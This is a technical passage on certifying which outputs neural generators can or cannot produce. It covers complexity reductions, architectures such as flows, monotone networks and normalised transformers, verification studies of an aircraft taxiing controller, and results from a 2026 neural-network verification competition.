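- **Nothing else varies.** Users can't upload a starting image or a latent vector, or change the image size or the number of sampling steps.
- **The run used the deployed system,** with the same weights, software and number precision.

Most of these conditions concern the code around the network, which is easy to change after certification. A software update that alters how the service turns seeds into noise makes the 50 days of work irrelevant, even if the network stays the same.

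An auditor can't save much work by checking a sample of the log. If a dishonest developer has hidden one bad seed, checking a million random seeds has about a 0.02% chance of finding it, so the auditor has to either repeat the whole run or trust whoever did it. A large sample with no bad seeds does show that they are rare, but that is a weaker claim than that none exist.

The number of cases also multiplies quickly. Letting users choose among 1,000 approved prompts increases the time on one machine from 50 days to 136 years.

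### Structure that removes cases

Developers often restrict inputs by a rule rather than a list, for instance with a template, a grammar, or the assumption that realistic inputs lie near some curved surface of low dimension (a data manifold). A strict rule can still leave a huge number of inputs:

| Permitted inputs | Number |
|---|---|
| Template with three slots and 50 choices for each | 125,000 |
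| 100 switches, at most three of them on | 166,751 |
| 100 brackets, correctly nested | about $2\times10^{27}$ |
| 100 switches, any setting | about $1.3\times10^{30}$ |

The first two rules make enumeration easy. The bracket grammar accepts only one in 640 strings of opening and closing brackets, but that still leaves too many to check one by one. The last row is the set of inputs in Duman Keles and Hegde's first theorem. It contains only the corners of the box, and the hardness proof still holds.

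Restricting the inputs to a low-dimensional manifold doesn't guarantee easy certification either. If a simple network maps two coordinates to the realistic latent vectors, one can put it in front of the generator and count regions with $d=2$. But a one-dimensional curve can run along the edges of an $n$-dimensional cube and visit all $2^n$ corners, and a deep network with one input can trace such a curve by repeated folding. Certifying that an output never occurs along this curve can be as hard as certifying it for all the corners.

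### Taxiing with two latent coordinates

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues used a generator with very few inputs to verify a controller that steers an aircraft along a runway. From a picture taken by a camera on the wing of a Cessna 208B, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, $\hat p$, and its heading error, $\hat\theta$. The controller then sets the steering angle to $-0.74\hat p-0.44\hat\theta$.

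The pictures have only $8\times16$ pixels, but that makes 128 inputs, and nobody knows how to specify which combinations of pixel values look like a runway. So Katz and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. It has four inputs: the aircraft's true position and heading, and two latent coordinates for everything else that varies, such as whether a centreline dash is visible. They then connected the generator to the controller and verified the combined network.

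They divided the possible positions and headings into $128\times128=16{,}384$ cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle that any state in the cell and any permitted latent vector could cause. From these angles they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next, rounding outward so as not to miss any. This gave two results:

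- The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided the heading error is reasonably small. Some cells near the edge, where the aircraft points away from the centre, remained inconclusive.
- If it starts on the runway with a heading error of at most 10 degrees, it reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

The verifier split the range of inputs into smaller boxes and bounded the steering angle on each, until the bounds were within $10^{-4}$ of the optimum. Limiting the inputs helped because halving each input's range once gives 16 boxes for four inputs but $2^{128}$ for 128 pixels. The region count doesn't explain why this was feasible, since the verifier didn't enumerate regions. Each of the generator's four hidden layers has 256 units, so even with four inputs the upper bound is about $1.8\times10^8$ regions for the first layer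 alone and about $10^{33}$ for all four.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) repeated the analysis with less rounding. The original method rounds the set of reachable states outward to whole cells after every step. Cai, Fan and Bak instead joined two steps into one larger network and rounded only after the second. In their runs, the region where the aircraft ends up shrank from 661 cells with the original method to 240. But each additional step adds another image and two more latent coordinates. Their method took 51 hours of computing when it analyzed one step at a time and 3,955 hours when it analyzed two, partly because the network was twice as deep.

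The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. An unreachable output is normally the good news in a certificate, but here it is a gap, because a real camera might produce that image anyway. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how close the generator comes to each training image $o$, by solving

$$\min_{z}\|G(z,s)-o\|_2$$

over the two latent coordinates $z$, with $s$ fixed at the state in which the simulator took the image. This is approximate inversion, and with two latent coordinates a verifier can solve it for every image in the training set. A minimum above 0 certifies that the generator can't produce that image in that state. For the generator they chose, even the worst-matched image differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. Another generator, which they rejected, left out large parts of the centreline dashes.

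The researchers also narrowed the permitted inputs. They had trained the generator with latent coordinates between $-1$ and 1, but the first verification results revealed odd-looking images near the limits, so they cut the range to $\pm0.8$, which removed 36% of the latent square. They report that this hardly affected how well the generator matched the training images. That is the right thing to check, because removing the latent vectors that cause trouble could make any controller look safe.

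Cai and colleagues' second example, an emergency braking system, shows how much such a limit can exclude. They list its generator's four latent coordinates as standard normal, but the verification restricts each to $\pm0.01$. Only about four in a billion random draws meet all four restrictions. The analysis covers every distance and speed in a cell, but hardly any of the image variation the latent coordinates were meant to provide.

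Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that a box of latent values in such a generator doesn't correspond to any clear range of real conditions. They train generators whose latent coordinates are physical quantities, such as the lighting, so that a reviewer can understand what the permitted inputs mean. For the taxiing problem, their smallest generator has 50,000 parameters and reproduces unseen frames better than Katz and colleagues' 232,000-parameter generator. On the braking problem, they used Cai and colleagues' greyscale generator and decided all 10,000 cells, 38% of which had previously been left open, in 1,043 GPU-hours. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects any of these generators to a real camera.

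## Restricting the architecture

Before training a generator, a developer can choose its architecture with certification in mind. Some architectures make it easy to decide whether the network can produce a given output. Others can produce every output, so none can be ruled out. A few restrictions that seem helpful don't change the worst-case difficulty.

### One ReLU layer

A single linear program decides whether one ReLU layer with real inputs can produce a target, as Lei and colleagues showed, and limits on the latent coordinates only add inequalities to it. If the target is unreachable, the Farkas multipliers for this program are the whole certificate. (The inputs have to be real. With latent bits, even a single unit can be hard, as the Subset Sum network showed.)

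Checking for a near match is just as easy when distance is the largest difference in any pixel. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the weighted sum for pixel $j$ must be at most $x_j+\varepsilon$ and, if $x_j>\varepsilon$, at least $x_j-\varepsilon$. These constraints are also linear inequalities.

But if distance is the sum of the pixel differences, one layer is already hard. Take the layer $(\max(0,z),\max(0,-z))$ and the target $(1,1)$. The distance is 1 at $z=1$ and at $z=-1$, but 2 at $z=0$, so a tolerance of 1.5 accepts both ends and rejects the midpoint. A reduction can use this to push latent coordinates towards $\pm1$. Suppose no variable of a k-SAT formula occurs in more than $B$ clauses. Give each latent coordinate the units $\max(0,Bz_i)$ and $\max(0,-Bz_i)$, both with target $B$, and add the usual clause units $u_j$ with target 0. The distance is then

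$$Bn+B\sum_i\bigl||z_i|-1\bigr|+\sum_j u_j .$$

A satisfying assignment has distance $Bn$. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the distance is at least $Bn+1$ everywhere, because rounding each $z_i$ to the nearer of 1 and $-1$ raises the last sum by no more than it lowers the middle one. Ruling out outputs closer than $Bn+1$ therefore requires solving k-SAT.

### Working backwards through the layers

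In a deeper network, the linear program for the last layer usually has many solutions, and we don't know which of them the earlier layers can produce. This problem doesn't arise if each layer's output determines its input. Each positive output value gives a linear equation in the layer's inputs, so determining $k$ inputs requires $k$ positive outputs whose equations are independent.

Lei and colleagues prove that solving one linear system per layer recovers the latent vector with high probability if the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before, and the target is reachable. About half of the units are on for a typical input, so $2.1k$ units give roughly $1.05k$ equations for $k$ unknowns. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially with $k$.

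Certification requires showing that the target is unreachable, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The backward pass can still prove a target unreachable if the equations for some layer contradict each other, or if their only solution contains a negative hidden value or switches on a unit whose output should be 0. This conclusion holds for any weights, and the recovered vectors are a short certificate. But the pass can also get stuck at a layer with too few positive values, in which case it proves nothing.

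Even with random weights, the method fails on some reachable outputs. Suppose a layer is 2.1 times as wide as its input, and turn off any $k-1$ of its units by requiring each of their weighted sums to be $-1$. The inputs that satisfy this form a line. Far enough along the line in one direction, at least half of the remaining $1.1k+1$ units are off too. That leaves at most about $0.55k$ positive outputs, too few to determine $k$ unknowns. By the same count, a random layer must be at least about three times as wide as its input for every output to determine the input. The theorem therefore covers a latent vector chosen without looking at the weights, but an adversary who knows the weights can choose one for which the method fails.

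Trained weights aren't independent random numbers. Training may leave many units off for most inputs, or give several units nearly the same weights, and either can result in too few equations. Width alone doesn't guarantee enough equations, because copying the units of a clause network can make every layer wide enough but only repeats the existing equations. For a trained generator, the sensible approach is to run the backward pass on the target and see whether it reaches a contradiction.

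For targets with noise of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel, Lei and colleagues solve a linear program at each layer and recover the latent vector to within $(2/c)^d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of layers. The constant $c$ measures how much every large enough group of a layer's units must stretch its input. With $c=\tfrac12$ and four layers, the error can be $256\varepsilon$. Random layers five times as wide as their inputs satisfy the main assumption if the noise is small enough. Confirming a value of $c$ for trained weights is laborious, because a layer with 100 units has about $10^{28}$ groups of 60.

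### Leaky ReLU

A leaky ReLU unit multiplies a negative weighted sum by a small constant, say 0.1, instead of replacing it with 0, so the sum can be recovered exactly from the output. Lei and colleagues point out that a network of these units can be inverted without assuming random weights, as long as each weight matrix has full column rank, which is possible only if no layer is narrower than the one before. Each hidden vector can then come from at most one vector in the previous layer. Solving one linear system per layer therefore shows whether the network can produce a given output, even with trained weights and limits on the latent vector.

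Replacing ReLU units with leaky ones can also change whether an output is reachable. The toy network with ReLU units can't produce the image $(1,2)$. With leaky units, the input $(-4,6)$ gives $h_1=2$ and $h_2=-1$, which produces the image $(h_1+h_2,\,h_1)=(1,2)$. If the network had a third pixel equal to $h_2$, the first pixel would always be the sum of the other two, so $(1,2,3)$ would be unreachable.

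Near matches are still hard, because leaky units can imitate ordinary ones:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a)=\frac{\mathrm{Leaky}(a)+0.1\,\mathrm{Leaky}(-a)}{0.99}.$$

A leaky network can therefore compute the generator from the near-match reduction, which produces only entirely black or entirely white images. To satisfy the rank condition, the network can carry all its hidden values forward and output them as extra pixels, scaled down until they are almost black. These pixels determine the latent vector exactly, but their values are too small to affect a near match. Deciding whether the generator can produce a nearly black image still requires solving k-SAT.

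### Monotone and convex networks

A ReLU network with no negative weights is monotone, meaning that raising a latent coordinate never lowers any output. If the latent coordinates lie between $-1$ and 1, every pixel is brightest when all coordinates are 1 and darkest when all are $-1$. Running the network on these two inputs is therefore enough to check whether a pixel always stays below or above a given value. If the network has only one output, the two runs also determine exactly which values it can produce, because a continuous function takes every value between its minimum and its maximum.

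An exact target with several pixels requires some values to be high and others to be low at the same time, and monotonicity doesn't help with that. Take latent coordinates between 0 and 1 and the problem positive 1-in-3-SAT, which asks for exactly one true variable in each triple. Give each variable two coordinates, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and let the network output

- $x_i+y_i$, with target 1;
- $\max(0,x_i-\tfrac12)+\max(0,y_i-\tfrac12)$, with target $\tfrac12$;
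- $x_a+x_b+x_c$ for each triple, with target 1.

The first two targets force $x_i$ to be 0 or 1. Without them, setting every coordinate to $\tfrac13$ would satisfy all the triples. The network has one hidden layer and all its weights are 0 or 1, so range membership is NP-complete even under these restrictions.

An input-convex network may have negative weights only in its first layer, which makes each output a convex function of the latent vector. A linear program can find an output's minimum by requiring only that each unit's output $h$ satisfy $h\ge0$ and $h\ge s$, where $s$ is the unit's weighted sum. Later weights are never negative, so raising $h$ above its true value can't lower the network's output. This makes it easy to certify that a pixel never gets darker than 0.2.

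Certifying that a pixel never gets brighter than 0.8 can be hard for an input-convex network, because it means maximising a convex function. Suppose each vertex $i$ of a graph has a latent coordinate $z_i$ between $-1$ and 1, and the network adds up $|z_i-z_j|$ over all the edges. This network is input-convex, since $|a|=\max(0,a)+\max(0,-a)$. Its maximum is reached at a corner, where every coordinate is 1 or $-1$ and the output is twice the number of edges between the vertices at 1 and the vertices at $-1$. Finding the maximum is therefore the NP-hard problem Max-Cut. For a triangle, at most two of the three edges can join the two groups, so the output ranges from 0 to 4. An output of $-1$ is clearly impossible because no term is negative, but ruling out 5 requires the argument about cuts.

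### Flows can produce everything

Normalizing flows are generators built entirely from invertible layers. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, trace them to work by Rezende and Mohamed in 2015. A typical layer copies half of the coordinates and shifts the other half by an amount that depends on the copied ones, for example

$$(y_1,y_2)=(z_1,\;z_2+z_1^2).$$

The shift can be arbitrarily complicated, because inverting the layer only requires subtracting it. If the latent vector can be any real vector, the network can produce every output.

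If the inputs are limited, however, flows are among the easiest networks to certify exactly. The image $(3,1)$ comes only from the latent vector $(3,-8)$, which serves as a certificate that the flow cannot produce the image if both latent coordinates must lie between $-4$ and 4. Ruling out near matches is hard again, because a flow can scale down both $z_1$ and $z_2$ in its output, so that only the shift matters.

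### Why a normalised block covers every output

A function is surjective if it produces every possible output. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that many components of modern networks are surjective although nobody designed them to be invertible. Their main result concerns blocks of the form

$$g(x)=x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x)),$$

where $f$ is any continuous function. LN stands for layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Most current transformers, the networks behind language models, consist of such blocks.

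Normalisation keeps the input of $f$ bounded, so the length of $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ never exceeds some number $M$. In one dimension, $x$ plus a bounded continuous term runs from minus infinity to plus infinity and must take every value on the way. In higher dimensions, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result:

1. Fix a target $y$ and define $F(x)=y-f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$.
2. The length of $F(x)$ is at most $\|y\|+M$, so $F$ maps the ball of radius $\|y\|+M+1$ into itself.
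3. By Brouwer's theorem, some point of the ball satisfies $F(x)=x$.
4. For this point, $x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x))=y$, so the block produces $y$.

This holds for all weights. A chain of surjective blocks is surjective too, so the result extends to whole transformers.

The proof requires LN to be continuous, and LN is continuous only because real implementations include a small constant in the denominator. Jiang and Haghtalab leave the constant out to simplify their formulas, but the theorem is false without it. Suppose $f$ returns its input unchanged and LN has no learned scale or offset. The block then raises the standard deviation of a vector's entries from $\sigma$ to $\sigma+1$, so it cannot produce any output with a standard deviation strictly between 0 and 1. With a constant of $10^{-5}$ added to the variance, the block can produce an output with standard deviation 0.5, but only from an input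 whose entries have a standard deviation of about 0.0018. The input that the theorem guarantees may therefore be very unusual.

Other components give mixed results. Jiang and Haghtalab call an architecture almost always surjective if, for all weights outside a set of volume zero, the outputs it cannot produce have volume zero. Retention, a simplified form of attention, has this property, but ordinary attention does not. In ordinary attention, each position of a sequence takes a weighted average over itself and earlier positions. For example, with sequences of two numbers, a key-query product of $-1$ and a value weight of 1, if the first output is 0, the second is $a/(1+e^{a^2})$, where $a$ is the second input. This is never more than 0.28, so the output $(0,1)$ is unreachable.

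Two-layer ReLU networks without normalisation aren't almost always surjective either, because the weights leading to one output coordinate can all be positive, and then that coordinate can't fall below its bias. With 100 hidden units and random signs, however, the chance of this is $2^{-100}$ per coordinate, which is too small to rely on.

### What surjectivity assumes about the inputs

The theorem lets the input be any real vector, but the same argument gives partial answers when every coordinate must lie between $-R$ and $R$. Let $M$ now be the largest absolute value that any entry of $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ can take. With $R=10$ and $M=3$, one block can produce every target whose entries all lie between $-7$ and $7$, and no target with an entry above $13$ in absolute value. The argument doesn't settle the targets in between. Each further block widens this gap by its own $M$ at each end, so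 for a deep network the argument may not guarantee that any target can be produced.

The theorem also requires the input to have as many coordinates as the output. A ReLU generator that turns 512 latent coordinates into a million pixels has a range made of finitely many flat pieces, each with at most 512 dimensions. These pieces have no volume in the space of images, so almost every image is unreachable, but proving that a particular image is unreachable may be hard.

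Many image diffusion models can meet this condition because they start from noise with as many coordinates as the image. A deterministic sampler repeatedly adds a small multiple of a velocity that a network computes from the current image. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that this network usually normalises its input first, so each step has the form of the block above, and every image can be produced from some starting noise. But if a service computes its noise from a 32-bit seed, it can produce only a tiny fraction of possible images, even though the model is surjective when any starting noise is allowed.

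Their robotics example is a walking controller that reads its past observations and actions and outputs the next action. They prove that for almost any sequence of actions, including dangerous ones, some sequence of observations makes the controller output it. Here too the observations are arbitrary vectors, which a real camera or joint sensor may never produce.

They also made GPT-2, an early language model, output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, which can't have been in its training data. To do this, they chose the input vectors freely, whereas a user can only choose tokens. They conclude that a model's ability to reproduce a text is weak evidence that it was trained on that text, especially when the inputs are far from normal use.

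A transformer is no longer surjective when it generates step by step, feeding its own output vector back in as the next input. Each block adds a bounded amount to its input, so for any prompt the second output vector lies within a fixed distance of the first. The transformer can never produce a pair of vectors further apart than that. This is a rare example of a certificate that holds for all prompts, but it applies to vectors inside the network rather than to text.

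### Two layers and simple weights

The clause networks for unrestricted real inputs had four layers, because they needed a clamp. NP-hardness doesn't depend on this. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, use one hidden layer and a single output,

$$f(z)=\sum_{\text{edges }ij}w_{ij}\,|z_i-z_j|,$$

where the edge weights $w_{ij}$ can be positive or negative. The output is positive for some $z$ exactly when the edges between some group of vertices and the rest have a positive total weight. For a triangle with edge weights 3, $-2$ and $-2$, the input $(1,0,0)$ gives $3-2=1$. If the first weight is 1 instead of 3, the output is never positive, because $|z_1-z_2|$ is at most $|z_1-z_3|+|z_2-z_3|$.

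Doubling the input doubles the output, so if the output is ever positive, the network can produce exactly 1. Range membership is therefore NP-complete for a single target number, with no limits on the latent vector. If the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin, so certifying that the output never exceeds 0 is equally hard on a tiny ball around the origin, without the larger weights that rescaling required.

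Sälzer and Lange proved that range membership remains NP-hard even when all weights and biases come from $\{-c,0,d\}$, for any fixed positive $c$ and $d$. The networks in their proof have eight layers and two latent coordinates per variable, and they produce the constants they need by multiplying by $-c$ several times in a row. Reachability is still NP-hard when the weights and biases can only be $-c$ or $c$, if arbitrary linear inequalities may describe the permitted inputs and forbidden outputs.

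Limiting each unit to two inputs doesn't make certification easier in the worst case either. Limiting the total number of ReLU units makes it easier, because that limits the number of activation patterns.

### A bounded Lipschitz constant

A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $r$ never moves the output by more than $Lr$. This lets a certifier check infinitely many inputs with finitely many runs. Suppose the latent coordinates lie between $-1$ and 1, distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, and the tolerance is $\delta$. The certifier divides the box into cubes that extend $\delta/L$ from their centres in each direction, and runs the network at every centre. If all the outputs are at least $2\delta$ from the target, no input in the box gives an output closer than $\delta$. If one is closer than $2\delta$, the certifier has found an input whose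 output matches the target to within twice the tolerance.

This takes about $(L/\delta)^n$ runs. With $L=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, ten latent coordinates need ten billion runs and a hundred need $10^{100}$.

Under the hypothesis SH, no better use of the Lipschitz constant can avoid exponential growth. Suppose a network outputs the clause units of a 3-SAT formula together with $|z_1|,\dots,|z_n|$, and the target is 0 for each clause unit and 1 for each absolute value. Each clause unit uses three coordinates, so the Lipschitz constant is 3. If an output is within $\tfrac14$ of the target, each coordinate is within $\tfrac14$ of 1 or $-1$. Rounding every coordinate to the nearer of these changes a clause unit by less than $\tfrac34$, so each clause unit stays below 1. After rounding, a clause unit can only be 0 or 1, so it must be 0 and every clause holds. Dividing the outputs and the target by 3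 gives a network with Lipschitz constant 1 for which a tolerance of $\tfrac1{12}$ is as hard as 3-SAT.

The certifier also has to know $L$. Multiplying the bounds for individual layers is quick but can greatly overestimate it. For example, five layers with a bound of 4 each give 1,024, even if the true constant is close to 1. Froese and colleagues prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard for one hidden layer, and that even approximating it within any fixed factor is NP-hard for two. Input-convex networks are an exception. For a single output, Froese and colleagues' method finds the exact constant with $2n$ linear programs when the distance between inputs is the sum of their coordinate differences. It takes $2^n$ linear programs when the distance is the largest coordinate difference, as in the covering argument.

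### Deciding whether a network is injective or surjective

A network is injective if no two inputs give the same output. If every layer were injective, the backward pass through the layers would never fail on a reachable target, so a developer might want to check for injectivity once, before anyone chooses a target.

For one layer with $n$ inputs, the test is whether the units that are on have $n$ independent weight vectors in every region of the input space. The layer

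$$\bigl(\max(0,z_1-z_2),\;\max(0,z_2),\;\max(0,-z_1)\bigr)$$

fails it, since $(-2,-1)$ and $(-2,-0.5)$ both give $(0,0,2)$. Froese, Grillo and Skutella prove that deciding injectivity is coNP-complete, even if each unit takes only two inputs. They also derived a lower bound of $2^{\Omega(m+n)}$ steps for $m$ units from ETH, which no longer supports it. Their reductions have linear size, so SH still rules out an algorithm that takes $2^{(m+n)^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps.

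One algorithm searches for a region in which the active units have too few independent weight vectors. For $n$ inputs and $m$ units, it takes $(n+1)^n$ steps times a polynomial, whereas enumerating the regions takes about $m^n$. At each stage it finds at most $n+1$ units, at least one of which must be active, and tries them in turn. Each choice adds an independent vector, so the search is at most $n$ choices deep. For 1,000 units and five inputs, that means at most 7,776 branches instead of around $10^{15}$ regions.

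A second hidden layer destroys this advantage. Froese and colleagues take a network $f$ and add one more input $t$. The new network outputs $z$ unchanged, along with

$$t-2\max(0,t)+2\max(0,\,t-f(z)).$$

If $f(z)\le0$, this always increases with $t$. If $f(z)=1$, both $t=-1$ and $t=1$ give $-1$. The new network is therefore injective exactly when $f$ is never positive. Unless FPT = W[1], no algorithm for such networks has a running time in which the exponent of the network's size is independent of the number of inputs.

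A surjective network can produce every output value, so no certificate can exist for any target if the inputs are unlimited. A ReLU network with one output is surjective exactly when the same network without biases takes both positive and negative values, because the effect of the biases becomes negligible far from the origin. Froese, Grillo and Skutella prove that deciding whether such a network is surjective is NP-complete for one hidden layer. For two or more outputs, they don't know whether the problem is in NP, and they suspect that it is harder.

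With one latent coordinate, you can decide whether a bias-free network of any depth is surjective by running it at 1 and $-1$. Froese and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard with two latent coordinates if the depth is unlimited.

### Architectures side by side

The table covers exact matches unless it gives a tolerance. "Any" means the latent vector may be any real vector, and "box" means each of its coordinates has fixed limits.

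| Architecture | Permitted inputs | Status of range membership | Source or method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU layer | any, or box | polynomial time | Lei and colleagues |
| Random weights, each layer 2.1 times wider | any | polynomial time with high probability if the target is reachable | Lei and colleagues |
| Leaky ReLU, full column rank | any, or box | polynomial time | Lei and colleagues |
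| Monotone, one output | box | two runs of the network | evaluate two corners |
| Monotone, many outputs | box | NP-complete | reduction from 1-in-3-SAT |
| Input-convex, one output | box | easy below the minimum, NP-hard above the maximum | linear program; Max-Cut |
| Normalizing flow | any | always reachable | run the inverse |
| Normalizing flow | box | one run of the inverse | check the latent vector |
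| Transformer with normalised blocks | any sequence of vectors | always reachable | Jiang and Haghtalab |
| One hidden ReLU layer, one output | any | NP-complete | Froese, Grillo and Skutella |
| Weights from $\{-c,0,d\}$, eight layers | any | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| Lipschitz constant 1, tolerance $\tfrac1{12}$ | box | as hard as 3-SAT | clause units |

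## Running a complete verifier on one network

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves a property of a network or finds an input that violates it. To decide whether some permitted $z$ gives $G(z)=x$, it collects the limits on $z$, the equation of every unit and the target values, and looks for numbers that satisfy them all:

1. Compute a smallest and a largest value for each unit's weighted sum. A unit whose sum can't change sign is on or off throughout and needs no further attention.
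2. Replace every undecided unit by linear inequalities. If the target is impossible even under these looser conditions, it is unreachable.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on an input that the looser conditions allow. If the output is $x$, the search is over.
4. If it isn't, pick an undecided unit, create one branch in which it is on and one in which it is off, and return to step 1 in each.

This is called branch and bound. It always finishes, because every split leaves fewer undecided units, and the inequalities are exact once none remain. The running time depends on the network. The hardness results are about whole families of networks and don't predict the running time for a particular one.

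### Four units by hand

Let both latent coordinates lie between $-1$ and 1, and let the network compute

$$\begin{aligned}h_1&=\max(0,\;z_1+z_2+4), & h_2&=\max(0,\;z_1-z_2),\\ x_1&=\max(0,\;h_1-h_2), & x_2&=\max(0,\;h_1+h_2).\end{aligned}$$

Can it produce the image $(1.5,\,3.5)$?

The weighted sum of $h_1$ lies between 2 and 6, so this unit is always on and $h_1=z_1+z_2+4$. The sum of $h_2$ lies between $-2$ and 2, so its state is undecided. Both output units must be on because the target values are positive. That leaves two of the sixteen activation patterns.

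The target requires $h_1=2.5$ and $h_2=1$. With the usual relaxation, $h_2$ may take any value that is at least 0, at least $z_1-z_2$, and at most $(z_1-z_2+2)/2$. A linear program then finds the input $(-0.75,-0.75)$, where these inequalities allow $h_2=1$. But the real network has $h_2=0$ there and produces $(2.5,\,2.5)$, so the verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample. It splits on $h_2$:

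- With $h_2$ off, the two pixels are equal, and the target's pixels are not.
- With $h_2$ on, the first pixel is $2z_2+4$. This is never below 2, and the target needs 1.5.

Both branches are closed, so the image is unreachable. For the image $(3.5,\,5.5)$, the first branch closes for the same reason, but the second gives the input $(0.75,-0.25)$. Running the network on that input confirms that it produces the image.

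Tighter bounds save splits. There are several ways to bound the first pixel from below:

| Method | Calculation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | smallest $h_1$ minus largest $h_2$ | 0 |
| Linear bounds | minimum of $(z_1+3z_2)/2+3$ | 1 |
| Linear bounds after the split | minimum in either branch | 2 |

Interval bounds are loose here because they combine the minimum of $h_1$, at $(-1,-1)$, with the maximum of $h_2$, at $(1,-1)$, and no single input gives both. Linear bounds preserve how the units depend on the same latent coordinates, so they would have ruled out a first pixel of 0.5 without any split.

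### Three ways to organise the search

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe thirteen current verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The verifiers differ mainly in how they handle an undecided unit.

Mixed-integer programming passes the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. The encoding gives $h_2$ a switch $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1:

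$$h_2\ge0,\quad h_2\ge z_1-z_2,\quad h_2\le2\delta,\quad h_2\le z_1-z_2+2(1-\delta).$$

Setting $\delta=0$ forces $h_2=0$, and setting $\delta=1$ forces $h_2=z_1-z_2$. The optimiser first lets $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two inequalities then gives $h_2\le(z_1-z_2+2)/2$. The optimiser therefore starts from the same relaxation as before. The constant 2 comes from the bounds on the weighted sum. Looser bounds give larger constants and a weaker relaxation, so the optimiser has to branch more often.

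An SMT-based (satisfiability modulo theories) verifier treats the units' on-off states as variables in a logic formula and leaves the arithmetic to a separate solver. It guesses some of the states, and when the solver finds a contradiction, it records which guesses caused it and never repeats that combination. A contradiction that involves only three units excludes an eighth of all on-off settings, no matter where in the search it was found. NeuralSAT works this way.

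The most successful tools run branch and bound with linear bounds, without solving a linear program in every branch. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer and takes their minimum over the permitted box. It can bound an undecided unit with weighted sum $s$ from below by $\alpha s$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The program can improve $\alpha$ by gradient ascent, and stopping early still gives a valid bound, only a looser one. The $\beta$ in its name refers to nonnegative multipliers that bring the conditions from earlier splits into the bound. Nearly all of this is matrix arithmetic, so a GPU can work on many branches at once.

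When there are few latent coordinates, splitting the inputs can work better than splitting ReLU units. PyRAT, which came third, splits the input box for small problems and ReLU units for larger networks.

### The 2026 competition results

In July 2026 the organisers ran the tools on 3,373 queries from 24 benchmarks. Each tool ran on a rented cloud machine with either one GPU or 64 processor cores. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. NeuralSAT settled 78%.

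Ladner and colleagues also report that SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline, produced 544 proofs. It searches for a counterexample, computes linear bounds, and stops if neither gives an answer. Most of the winner's proofs therefore needed more than one round of bounds, although SuperSimple also ran without a GPU.

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per query | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
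|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Random 3-SAT formulas as networks | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | about 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, weights mostly $\pm1$ | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | up to 480 s | 36 of 45 |
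| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

The largest network in the table is among the easiest to verify, partly because some of its queries let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, but their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and such products are hard to bound with straight lines. On the traffic signs, all 36 settled queries were settled by counterexamples, so no tool proved any property there.

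The 3-SAT benchmark uses clause networks much like the ones in the hardness proofs, with up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. Half of the formulas are unsatisfiable. α,β-CROWN certified all 50 of these within the time limit, while nnenum, which computes sets of reachable outputs, certified only 3. Random formulas of this size are easy for ordinary SAT solvers too, so α,β-CROWN's result doesn't contradict the lower bounds.

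### Benchmarks that contain a generator

Three of the benchmarks include a generator. In each of them, a second network reads the generated image, and the query is about that network's output:

| Benchmark | Combined network | Parameters | Inputs | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | generates an obstacle at a given distance, then estimates the distance | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| LinearizeNN | the runway generator and steering controller from the taxiing study | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
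| Distribution shift | distorts a picture of a digit, then classifies it | 342,000–855,000 | 792, of which 784 are a fixed picture | 72 of 72 |

The cGAN benchmark comes closest to certifying a generator on its own. The generator takes a requested distance and four noise coordinates and produces an image of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. For each query, the verifier checks whether the estimated distance stays close to the requested one. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 queries, proving 8 and finding counterexamples to 12. The time limits for all 21 totaled six hours, an average of about 17 minutes each.

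A query about whether the generator can produce a particular image differs only in its last part, which replaces the distance estimator with an upper and a lower limit on each pixel. Extra pixels can help, because a verifier can close a branch as soon as one pixel cannot match. The competition doesn't include such a query, so its results don't show how often this would work.

Its queries also restrict all five inputs to small ranges. If each query covered a tenth of every input's range, covering the whole box would take 100,000 queries, or about 70 days at one minute each. Dividing the ranges of 512 latent coordinates the same way gives $10^{512}$ boxes.

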